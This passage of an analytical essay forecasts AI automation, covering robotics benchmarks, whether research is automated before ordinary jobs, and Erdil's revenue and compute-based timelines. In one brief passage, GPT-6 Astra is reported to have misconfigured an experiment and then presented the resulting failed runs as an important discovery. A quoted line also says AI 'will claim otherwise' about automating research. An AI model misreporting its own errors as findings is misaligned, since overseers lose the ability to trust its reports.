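| Benchmark score, two years after AI first reached it (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| Quality-adjusted price (Zhu) | about 2-fold | a little over 3 years |
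| Price of a completed task (Zhu) | none | never |

Erdil's argument depends on something like the trend in the last row continuing, or at least the one in the third. Zhu's measure is closer to what an employer pays for, so it deserves more weight here than the benchmarks. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article made the same point, noting that real work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result. Another suspected that investors' subsidies explain part of the fall in prices. But neither estimate measures speed, which Erdil's three figures compare. A cheaper agent lets a company run more copies at once, but it doesn't make any copy finish sooner.

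### Robots in late 2026

In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to break a chore into steps, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. Other software had to carry out the movements, which turned out to be the harder problem. The following year, Google took a model that could interpret images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it could output a robot arm's movements directly. Engineers call this kind of system a vision-language-action model. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces this history.

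Google DeepMind released its latest robotics model in November 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable yet. Its predecessor, released in July, was much better with simple grippers than with hands. On a robot with five-fingered hands, the earlier model succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 per cent of attempts to screw one in, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With grippers, it succeeded in 90 per cent of precise insertions.

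Google DeepMind tested the new model on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0 to 93 per cent, and for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table from 29 to 75 per cent. The rate for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0 to 52 per cent, so the model still failed at this about half the time.

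In the best-known result, a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One Google model kept track of the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they achieved a 96 per cent success rate. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that this was a proof of concept, and that Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line ran.

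It is also unclear what counted as one success. If the figure refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, a third of the containers would have at least one error. A person with this job would also notice damaged parts, clear a jammed bin and help elsewhere when the line stopped. The trial therefore shows that a robot can do the central, repetitive task of a factory job in a real factory, but not that it could replace the worker.

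Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a broader but less realistic test. General-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and factory tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts, each in a room with a new layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

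The successes were unevenly spread across tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part on to a cart, and every model could walk to a goal without knocking anything over. These four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. This pattern closely fits Moravec's paradox. Even the models' best skills make up only a small part of any job, since someone else had chosen each task and set up the room.

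The RoboColiseum contest showed the same pattern. Language models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to it at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it easily after the researchers told it to use the handles. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already handle the movement.

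A robot that misunderstands its surroundings can be a more serious problem than one that drops a dish. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, gave Claude models everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as simulations in which the model controlled a robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

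Progress has nevertheless been faster than the paradox suggests. Playground rates robot-control systems by the odds that they outscore an older system on the same test. The leading system's odds doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. On precision tasks, systems made no measurable progress in the year to August, but the leading system's odds then rose 21-fold in three months. Higher odds against an older system do not show that a robot can do a chore such as washing dishes, but the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time also rose, from 25 to 43 per cent.

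General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system built for robots. Playground thinks AI companies have begun training these models specifically for robot control, because the models have improved more than better coding or general ability would predict. If so, the shortage of data was a larger obstacle than the difficulty of reproducing skills refined by evolution. The models are still too slow for most physical work. Williams reports that OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra paused for seconds before each movement, and quotes a doctoral student who said its abilities had shocked people but called it "not very useful" for now.

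### An order without dates

In an essay in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan denies that the paradox can predict anything. He points out that nobody has tested it, doubts the evolutionary explanation, and thinks the paradox mainly reflects which problems AI researchers consider worth studying. They don't study tasks that are easy for both people and computers, and they rarely attempt tasks that look hopeless for both. The remaining tasks are those on which people and machines differ, so the pattern looks stronger than it is.

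*Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* takes the milder view that difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are little related, rather than opposites. It argues that a task's being easy for people therefore reveals little about how hard it will be to automate. The availability heuristic is people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

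Erdil disagrees with that conclusion. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, so the same tasks should tend to be hard for both, after accounting for what evolution has favoured. He admits that his account is speculative. A fair test would be to take a random sample of tasks, rank them by how much people's ability varies, and see whether machines mastered them in that order. Until someone does this, the paradox reasonably explains why laundry has taken longer to automate than algebra, but it is a less reliable guide to which office jobs will be automated last.

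Even if forecasters knew the order in which machines will acquire skills, they would not know how far apart the steps are. Robots could take over physical work two years after software takes over office work, or thirty years after. People who predicted when robots would arrive have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who promised in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

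Pessimists have made the opposite mistake of underestimating what computers would learn to do. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne, who assumed that computers could take over a task only if programmers planned for every contingency. Machine learning soon made that unnecessary. The essay therefore argues for reasoning from first principles, such as comparisons with the brain, over extrapolating from what AI cannot yet do. This is a good reason not to treat robots' current inability to load a washing machine as permanent, but it doesn't support a forecast that the inability will last 20 years.

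Playground's projections vary widely with the assumed pace of progress. If progress continues at the pace since September, the best language model will complete about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks within a year, at about $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it will complete about a quarter of them.

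## Whether research will be automated before ordinary jobs

The order in which machines acquire skills does not settle the order in which they take over jobs, because most jobs need several skills at once. Erdil and Barnett think research needs so many that AI will take over much of the ordinary workforce before it can replace researchers. Their argument in the Epoch AI essay has three steps:

1. A researcher's job takes much more than abstract reasoning. Researchers also run long projects on their own initiative, use ordinary software, interpret images, work with colleagues and often handle equipment.
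2. An AI system with all these skills could already do most other jobs, because those jobs need fewer of them.
3. AI will therefore automate a large share of ordinary work before it takes over research completely.

AI can do a whole job only when it has every skill the job requires. Suppose, for illustration, that AI masters reasoning in 2026, office software in 2028, long independent projects in 2031 and skilled manual work in 2036. It could then replace in 2028 a bookkeeper, who needs only reasoning and office software, but could not replace until 2036 a medical scientist, who needs all four.

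But AI also cannot replace a nurse until 2036, while it can replace an AI researcher, who does no manual work, in 2031. The argument holds only for jobs that need no skills beyond those an AI researcher needs.

### Counting the tasks in a research job

To support the first step, Erdil and Barnett took 14 tasks that medical scientists do, as listed in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and judged whether AI could do each one with only linguistic, logical or mathematical abilities. They decided that it could write journal articles, apply for grants and teach doctors, but not handle toxic materials or operate an electron microscope. In all, they judged that AI could do six of the 14 tasks with those abilities alone, but only one of the five most important.

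Weighting tasks by their importance scores lowers the six reasoning tasks' share of the job only slightly, from 43 to 40 per cent. The judgements about individual tasks matter more. Erdil and Barnett decided that planning and directing studies takes more than reasoning, though scientists do much of it at a desk. They gave the same answer for studying "animal and human health and physiological processes", which is too vague to judge. Changing those two answers would raise the number of reasoning tasks to eight.

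They also asked GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need complex use of a computer, and those that need a person to be physically present. They concluded that much of research involves physical work and acting independently.

This is weak evidence. Counting tasks gives a task that takes ten minutes a week as much weight as one that fills most days. The task descriptions are also very broad, as Epoch AI's own staff later complained in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Their example was a computer scientist's task of analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

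The biggest weakness is that Erdil and Barnett labelled only research occupations, although their claim compares researchers with other workers. Waiters and care workers probably have even fewer tasks that need only reasoning, so a low score for researchers cannot show that AI will replace them later than other workers. The scores for medical scientists are also weak evidence about AI researchers, who don't handle toxic samples.

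Epoch AI has made a better list for AI research. It divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than 60 tasks, such as watching a training run for problems or keeping a large cluster of chips working. Epoch split a task in two whenever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times. It rated each task on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) through 3 (AI does large pieces under close direction) to 5 (AI does everything with little or no human help). The ratings are subjective, but repeating them every few months would show the order in which AI takes over the work.

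The compilers also point out that automated researchers may not need to do everything human researchers do. For example, they might exchange results without writing memos. That weakens the first step of Erdil and Barnett's argument, since a research job may require some skills only because people do it.

### Some tasks, most tasks or the whole job

Erdil and Barnett's argument holds only for whole jobs. AI can do one of a researcher's tasks without the skills for the rest, so the argument is consistent with AI proving theorems years before it can run a shop.

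Coding may be one of the first office tasks that AI automates, even though software engineering may be one of the last office jobs it automates fully, according to Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They expected AI to write the vast majority of code soon, but saw this as the continuation of an old trend. Compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, have long produced almost all machine code. Features that took a web developer in 2000 a lot of custom code now take a few lines. Employment of software engineers still grew over those 25 years.

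Erdil and colleagues expect engineers to spend more time planning, testing and coordinating with other teams as AI writes more code. They count the profession as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. They think this will require AI that can do nearly everything a person can do at a computer.

If engineers keep moving to whatever work AI can't yet do, this definition almost guarantees that their profession will be among the last to be automated. The same could be true of bookkeepers who become financial advisers. A fair comparison would fix the list of tasks in advance and measure how much of each profession's 2025 work AI does now. By that measure, software engineering is probably far more automated than most jobs. Clark reported in his Import AI newsletter in May 2026 that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI laboratories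 coded entirely through AI systems.

Researchers' jobs change in the same way. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives an example from his own work. If AI became better than Epoch's staff at preparing questions for their podcast, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho expects AI to be able to do large parts of his current job between 2027 and 2029, but to need several more years to replace him.

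But AI could transform research without doing the whole job. Suppose it does 90 per cent of a researcher's work a hundred times as fast, while the researcher does the rest at the old pace. The whole job then goes about nine times as fast, if nothing else holds it up. If AI did only half the work at that speed, the job would go about twice as fast. Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues argue more generally in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the slowest part of research limits the overall pace.

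Even if people keep the last few tasks in AI research for many years, as Erdil and Barnett's argument predicts, research could still speed up enormously. Partial automation could also eliminate many ordinary jobs. An employer whose AI does 90 per cent of the bookkeeping may keep only one bookkeeper out of ten, even though AI has not fully automated the profession.

### Why AI research might come early

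A published reply to the essay gives five reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other computer work. One is that researchers are paid more. If the first AI system able to do a whole job costs $200 an hour, replacing a researcher who earns $500 an hour would save money, but replacing a bookkeeper who earns $30 would not. AI has been much cheaper than this so far. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of AI agents on physics research from start to finish, an average run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting took 1.7 hours and cost $27, or about $16 an hour. At that price, companies don't need to reserve AI for their best-paid work. The argument from pay would matter again if systems that can replace researchers were far more expensive.

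Two other reasons are that exceptional ability matters more in research than in most jobs, and that failed attempts do less harm. A scientist can have many bad ideas and still succeed with one good one, whereas a surgeon has to avoid mistakes. An AI system that solves a problem in only one attempt out of 50 could still be useful in research if a computer can check every answer. At $27 an attempt, a solution would cost $1,350 on average, which is cheap for an important theorem.

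This seems the best of the objections, but it depends on ideas being easy to test. It applies more to mathematics than to medicine, where testing an idea can take a clinical trial, and only partly to AI research, where a test may use a lot of computing power.

The remaining reasons are light regulation and AI companies' own expertise. No law reserves AI research for licensed professionals, and AI companies understand the work, own years of records they can train on and can choose to automate it first. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. That rate cannot last long, because it would multiply use 4,000-fold in a year, and heavy use of agents doesn't prove that they are good at research. But it does show that AI companies are trying to automate their own work without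 waiting for the rest of the economy.

Some industry analysts also doubt that AI will spread broadly at first. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to be concentrated in fields that gain most from the best models. Their test of AI models covers 11 such fields and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. This differs somewhat from the view that research will be automated first, because the 11 fields include law, finance and cybersecurity, where most of the work is not research, as well as biology, chip design and self-improving AI.

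### Mathematics and biology in 2026

By late 2026, AI was contributing to mathematical research but had not yet replaced ordinary workers on a large scale. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the model had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of expert-level mathematics.

Mathematicians also took up AI quickly in their work. Abrishami (2026) found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of new mathematics papers whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4 per cent in April to 25 per cent in August. In 6 per cent of the August papers, authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

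In October, Epoch AI found that 17 per cent of new biology papers acknowledged using language models. If laboratory work slows automation, one would expect this gap between biology and mathematics, but mathematicians may just be more willing to disclose that they used AI.

Erdil and Barnett rejected the idea that AI would "first automate science, then automate everything else". For reasoning tasks in mathematics, that idea now looks closer to the truth than their essay does. Erdil has a partial defence, because he predicted in 2024 that AI would master the abstract reasoning in science early. But a reader who took the essay to mean that AI would take over office work before contributing much to mathematical research would have been surprised by 2026.

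The whole-job version of their claim has held so far. Mathematicians have to decide what is worth working on, which FrontierMath doesn't test because it supplies the problems. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes using language models to find references, write code, look for counterexamples and attempt proofs. The models "still need considerable supervision", so when one produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three other models to find mistakes and then reads it critically himself.

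The claim is nevertheless most likely to fail first in pure mathematics, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and can often check an answer by reasoning alone. András Juhász of the University of Oxford says in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that he and other mathematicians fear for their jobs.

### Tests on everyday work

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI could replace its staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 version of the test in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. The models made one attempt at each task without human help, and Epoch's researchers graded the results against a checklist of what they would expect from a colleague.

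*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

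In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models, and again none met its standard for employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

A model that meets 65 per cent of the requirements may be closer to replacing people than its failures suggest, or much further away. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model's chance of meeting each is independent of the others. At 65 per cent per requirement, it completes the whole task about once in 5,500 attempts. At 90 per cent, it succeeds 12 per cent of the time, and at 97 per cent, 54 per cent. Improving from 90 to 97 per cent could therefore make AI useful for many tasks almost at once. But the requirements that models still fail are probably the hardest, so the last few percentage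 points could take longest.

The choice of tasks also partly explains why AI failed every one. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task that AI masters, the remaining tasks will always be ones it hasn't mastered.

The tests are ambiguous about whether research will be automated before ordinary jobs. Models were good at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis and bad at work that needed judgement, and research and ordinary jobs each involve both kinds. Fable 5.1 failed at designing experiments and also at graphic design, where it produced a chart too crowded to read.

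Routine work can be harder for AI than technical work. In February 2026, Ho asked AI agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack and Epoch's own website, a chore that takes him about two hours. One agent copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. Ho also asked for a working copy of the website for *GATE*, Epoch's economic model, which he thought would take a person several days. The AI built a site that worked but showed wrong numbers. He thought AI had an even chance of managing the website task by late 2027, and of managing the copying task by mid-2028. If he is right, AI will do some research programming before it can do a clerical chore, contrary to the second step of Erdil and Barnett's argument.

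Other tests support their ordering. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 30 per cent of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, which scientists drew from their own research. It scored 66 per cent on long tasks in banking, law and consulting in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. But test designers choose how difficult their tests are, so the difference may reflect those choices. Mercor also recruits experts to help AI companies, which gives it an interest in such office work being seen as important.

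Most occupations have too few benchmark questions to allow a comparison. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* covers 29 benchmarks and 923 occupations, and only 208 of the occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions.

AI research is still only partly automated. Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra the automated research intern he had wanted, but an intern works under supervision. In October 2026, Owen and Bye of Epoch AI answered the question of whether AI could automate AI research with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

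### Jobs and productivity

If AI had already replaced ordinary workers on a large scale, the effect should be visible in productivity figures. If AI had taken over the work of 5 per cent of American workers in a year without reducing output, output per hour of human work would have risen by about 5 per cent on top of its usual growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for 2026 show no such jump.

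However, national figures can hide losses in a single profession. The United States has around 1.7 million software engineering jobs, according to Epoch AI, or about 1 per cent of all jobs. If a fifth of them disappeared, 340,000 people would lose their jobs, but national productivity would barely change.

Employment in one profession can also be a misleading measure of automation, because cheaper work attracts more customers. If AI halves the time each software project takes and companies order three times as many projects, they need 50 per cent more engineers even though AI does much of the work. A fall in employment would not prove that AI was responsible either, since companies also cut jobs when borrowing is expensive or after hiring too many people.

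Total pay is a better guide to which jobs AI companies will target next. American software engineers together earn about $226 billion a year, based on a median salary of $133,000. That is roughly nine times the total for professional writers. Ho expects AI companies to concentrate on coding and finance rather than writing, partly because of pay and partly because good writing is harder to measure. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that companies target the work with the largest total wages, but it also makes programming, and with it much of AI research, an early target.

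### Which version of the claim holds up

AI does not always become able to do ordinary tasks before research tasks. In August 2026 some mathematicians were already crediting AI with a substantial part of their research, and in October the best models still could not design a graphic to Epoch's standard. AI will probably do many office jobs in full before it does the whole job of a laboratory scientist, mainly because laboratory scientists work with their hands. But nurses, plumbers and cooks do too, so their jobs would also be automated late. The need for manual work therefore does not show that AI will automate most of the economy before research.

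For AI researchers, the claim is much less certain. They work on computers, and AI still lacks some skills they need, such as choosing good questions and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. But many managers, lawyers and designers need those skills too. Jobs that consist mostly of well-defined tasks will probably be automated first, and the others may be automated at about the same time as AI research. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) already considers the newest Claude model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that most jobs also involve much else.

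Staffing levels could settle the question within a few years. If leading AI companies stopped needing most of their researchers while banks, insurers and government offices employed about as many people as before, even the whole-job version of Erdil and Barnett's claim would have failed in the most important case, AI research. If those offices cut most of their staff first, while AI companies were still competing for researchers, Erdil and Barnett would have been right.

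## Forecasts of full automation from computing power and revenue

In April 2025 Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work was about 2045, and he gave it a 30 per cent chance of happening within ten years. A constant 3.4 per cent chance each year would give almost exactly these figures. Erdil relied on two calculations, one of how fast the AI industry's revenue is growing and one of how much computing power AI would need to match human brains.

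He distrusts forecasts that extend some measure of how intelligent AI seems, because nobody knows how impressive a system must be before it can do every remote job. Other trends give very different answers. Extending the trend in labour's share of the American economy, for example, would put full automation at least a century away. Revenue at least measures something customers pay for.

### The revenue calculation

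Erdil first estimated what people earn from remote work, and took this as the revenue that would correspond to AI doing all of it:

1. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 per cent of wages. That comes to about $7.4 trillion a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion if other countries had the same mix of jobs.
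3. Most countries have fewer remote jobs, so Erdil lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

He then looked at the chipmaker Nvidia, because it publishes its results every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI laboratories. Nvidia sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024. Annual sales would have to rise 200-fold to reach $20 trillion. That is 7.6 doublings, which would take between seven and eight years at one doubling a year.

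Since early 2023, however, Nvidia's growth had looked more like a straight line. Its annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue times four) had risen by about $20 billion each quarter, or $80 billion a year, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thinks this is much too pessimistic because he expects automation to eventually pay for more automation. He chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles, rather than by half as it does on a straight line.

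If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate falls by 30 per cent with each doubling, the second takes 1.43 years and the third 2.04, and revenue reaches $20 trillion after 33 years. If the growth rate falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, the whole rise takes 18 years, and if it falls by 10 per cent, only 11. So Erdil isn't quite right when he writes that the exact figure of 30 per cent doesn't matter to his conclusion, because any slowdown would put full automation decades away.

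Erdil cites the internet as a precedent for a slowdown. Worldwide revenue of internet companies rose from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, doubling about once a year. After the dotcom crash it grew about ten times more slowly, and it is still below $10 trillion. Erdil expects AI to overcome such limits on growth only after it has automated much of the economy.

When Sharmake reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected to the choice of Nvidia because chip sales measure the resources going into AI, not the work it does. The objection is fair, since chip sales could soar during a bubble without AI replacing any workers. Another commenter thought sales had grown so fast because chip factories were switching from other customers to AI companies, and expected that to end between 2027 and 2033.

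The $20 trillion target is also doubtful, because AI could cost less than the people it replaces. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that Redwood Research found successful AI work on METR's programming tasks has cost about 3 per cent of what a person would charge. At that price, all of today's remote work would cost $600 billion a year, about five doublings short of the target. Employers would order more work if it were that cheap, so revenue would probably be higher. Even so, AI could automate all remote work well before revenue reached $20 trillion.

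### The brain calculation

Erdil's other calculation starts from the assumption that AI able to do all remote work will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people who do it now. His reasons are that AI still learns less efficiently than people and that its advantage in speed and cost shrinks on harder tasks. He then works out what the world could afford in 20 years:

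1. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10^20 operations.
2. Spending of $10 trillion a year, which he calls generous, would buy 3 × 10^33 operations a year.
3. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is about 10^26 FLOP per second.
4. At 10^15 FLOP per second each, the world's eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^24. The chips would have roughly ten times as much computing power.

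At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, one two-thousandth of the figure for human brains. Reaching 10^26 would take a 25,000-fold increase. Spending would have to rise about a hundredfold, and chips would have to become about 250 times cheaper, with their price halving every two and a half years.

Nobody knows the brain's computing power, or how efficiently future AI will use computing power, to within a factor of a hundred. An increase of 25,000 times in 20 years is 66 per cent a year, and at that rate a hundredfold change in the computing power required moves the date of full automation by about nine years. The date is about 2036 if the brain performs only 10^13 FLOP per second or AI uses computing power a hundred times more efficiently than Erdil assumes, and about 2054 if the brain performs 10^17 or AI is a hundred times less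 efficient. If spending never rose above $10 trillion, cheaper chips would have to provide all of the extra hundredfold increase, and the later date would move to about 2062.

Erdil's requirement may be too strict. His argument concerns people who do remote work, but his calculation counts every brain on Earth. If a billion people did remote work, matching their brains would take 10^24 FLOP per second, which is a hundredth of his figure and again gives a date of about 2036. But AI companies use much of their computing power for research and training. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). If that share were typical, the world would need three times as many chips, which would delay the date by about two years.

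AI workers also have advantages that a count of operations leaves out. A company can train a system once and run any number of copies, and it can reserve scarce chips for replacing the most productive people. Erdil accepts both points but thinks they will matter mainly in the long run. He notes that AI systems already had these advantages in 2025 and still earned no more per chip than a typical person produces.

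### Spreading probability over possible amounts of computing power

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy. She spread her probability over many possible amounts and compared them with several natural processes. One anchor was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations a second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, that is 10^24 FLOP. The highest anchor was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Estimates for training a neural network comparable in power to the brain fell in between.

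As a simplified example of how such a spread produces dates, suppose a forecaster divides the probability evenly among the 17 powers of ten between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, giving each about 6 per cent. If the largest training run grows tenfold every two years, the chance of transformative AI is about 3 per cent a year. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the lifetime anchor, without transforming the economy, so the forecaster would remove the probability below that point and raise the rest slightly. Once training runs grow more slowly, the yearly chance falls, which gives the forecast a long tail.

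Cotra put most of her probability on the middle anchors, which gave a median of about 2050. Two years later, she moved the median to about 2040.

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed another way to set the range in 2023, while they were at Epoch AI. Their "Direct Approach" uses measurements of language models instead of comparisons with nature. A hypothetical judge reads a text one word at a time to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If each word shifts the odds by 1 per cent on average, the judge needs about 460 words to reach odds of 100 to 1. If a better model reduces the shift to 0.01 per cent, the judge needs about 46,000 words, the length of a short book.

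Researchers have measured how this gap shrinks as models use more computing power, so they can estimate how much computing power a model would need to imitate a text of any length. A model that could write whole scientific papers no judge could tell from real ones should be able to do the reasoning behind them. The estimate is an upper limit, since learning a task may take less computing power than imitating people word for word, so it would rule out the highest part of Cotra's range. But it assumes that the measured trend continues far beyond the models tested, and it covers only work that people can record as text.

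In a public dialogue in late 2023, Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was about four years away, Cotra's about 13 and Erdil's about 40. The philosopher Toby Ord compares their full forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* and notes that all three have the same shape and overlap a lot, even though their medians are far apart. He thinks simply averaging them would be reasonable. Since then, Kokotajlo's dates have moved later, while Erdil's median has dropped from 40 years to 20 in about a year and a half. That is a larger revision than Erdil would still need to make to agree with Ord, whose own median is 2038.

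### Nvidia's revenue since the forecast

Nvidia has grown faster than Erdil expected. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, or $430 billion at an annual rate, compared with about $100 billion spent worldwide on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024. Annualised revenue rose by about $78 billion in the latest quarter, four times the earlier pace, so growth has not followed a straight line.

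Revenue would have to double about five and a half times to grow from $430 billion to $20 trillion. The table gives the year it would reach that level if the next doubling took one year and growth then slowed as shown.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Starting from $100 billion in 2024 | Starting from $430 billion in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2032 | 2032 |
| 10 per cent | 2035 | 2033 |
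| 20 per cent | 2042 | 2036 |
| 30 per cent | 2057 | 2041 |
| 50 per cent (a straight line) | 2223 | 2072 |

The date with no slowdown has not changed, because revenue has kept doubling about once a year. All the other dates have moved closer. Erdil's slowdown of 30 per cent implied that data-centre revenue would grow by about 60 per cent in the past year, but it grew by 110 per cent. Someone who accepted his method in 2025 should therefore have an earlier median now, perhaps around 2040. Erdil said he would be surprised if the industry's revenue doubled every year for eight years, and only about two of those years have passed.

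A slowdown may also be close. Nvidia forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the current quarter, up 12 per cent from the previous quarter, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the current quarter has an extra week. Adjusted to the usual 13 weeks, the forecast is about $121 billion, or growth of only 4 per cent. But the forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China, and Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, so the company does not appear to be preparing for a slump.

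The revenue of AI companies is a better measure of what customers get from AI than Nvidia's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion. At that rate, they take in about $108 billion a year together, which would have to double about seven and a half times to reach $20 trillion, two more times than Nvidia's revenue would.

Anthropic's recent revenue growth illustrates Erdil's warning about extending fast trends. In the three months to May 2026, its revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it 116-fold in a year. Wiblin calculated that even at its slightly slower pace since the start of the year, Anthropic's revenue would have equalled the whole world's GDP in early 2028. By May its annualised revenue was $47 billion. The third-quarter figure is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so revenue grew by about 45 per cent over roughly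 the next three months. That pace would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year, far less than 116-fold.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Researchers usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations per second, so by Erdil's estimate it matches one human brain in computing power. Nvidia's chips amounted to about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. In January 2026 the world total, including other companies' chips, was more than 15 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

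The total for mid-2026 is less certain. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the January figure would have grown to about 27 million by July. Figures in Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) imply a total of about 44 million. These totals are between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent of the computing power of all human brains. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, estimates for individual kinds of chip typically have error ranges that span a factor of two, and delivered chips may not be running yet.

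Both totals are well above the steady path in the brain calculation, on which 4 million would have grown to about 9 million by then, though part of the difference comes from counting all manufacturers. The new capacity added each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold a year in 2023, according to Mantell and Stewart.

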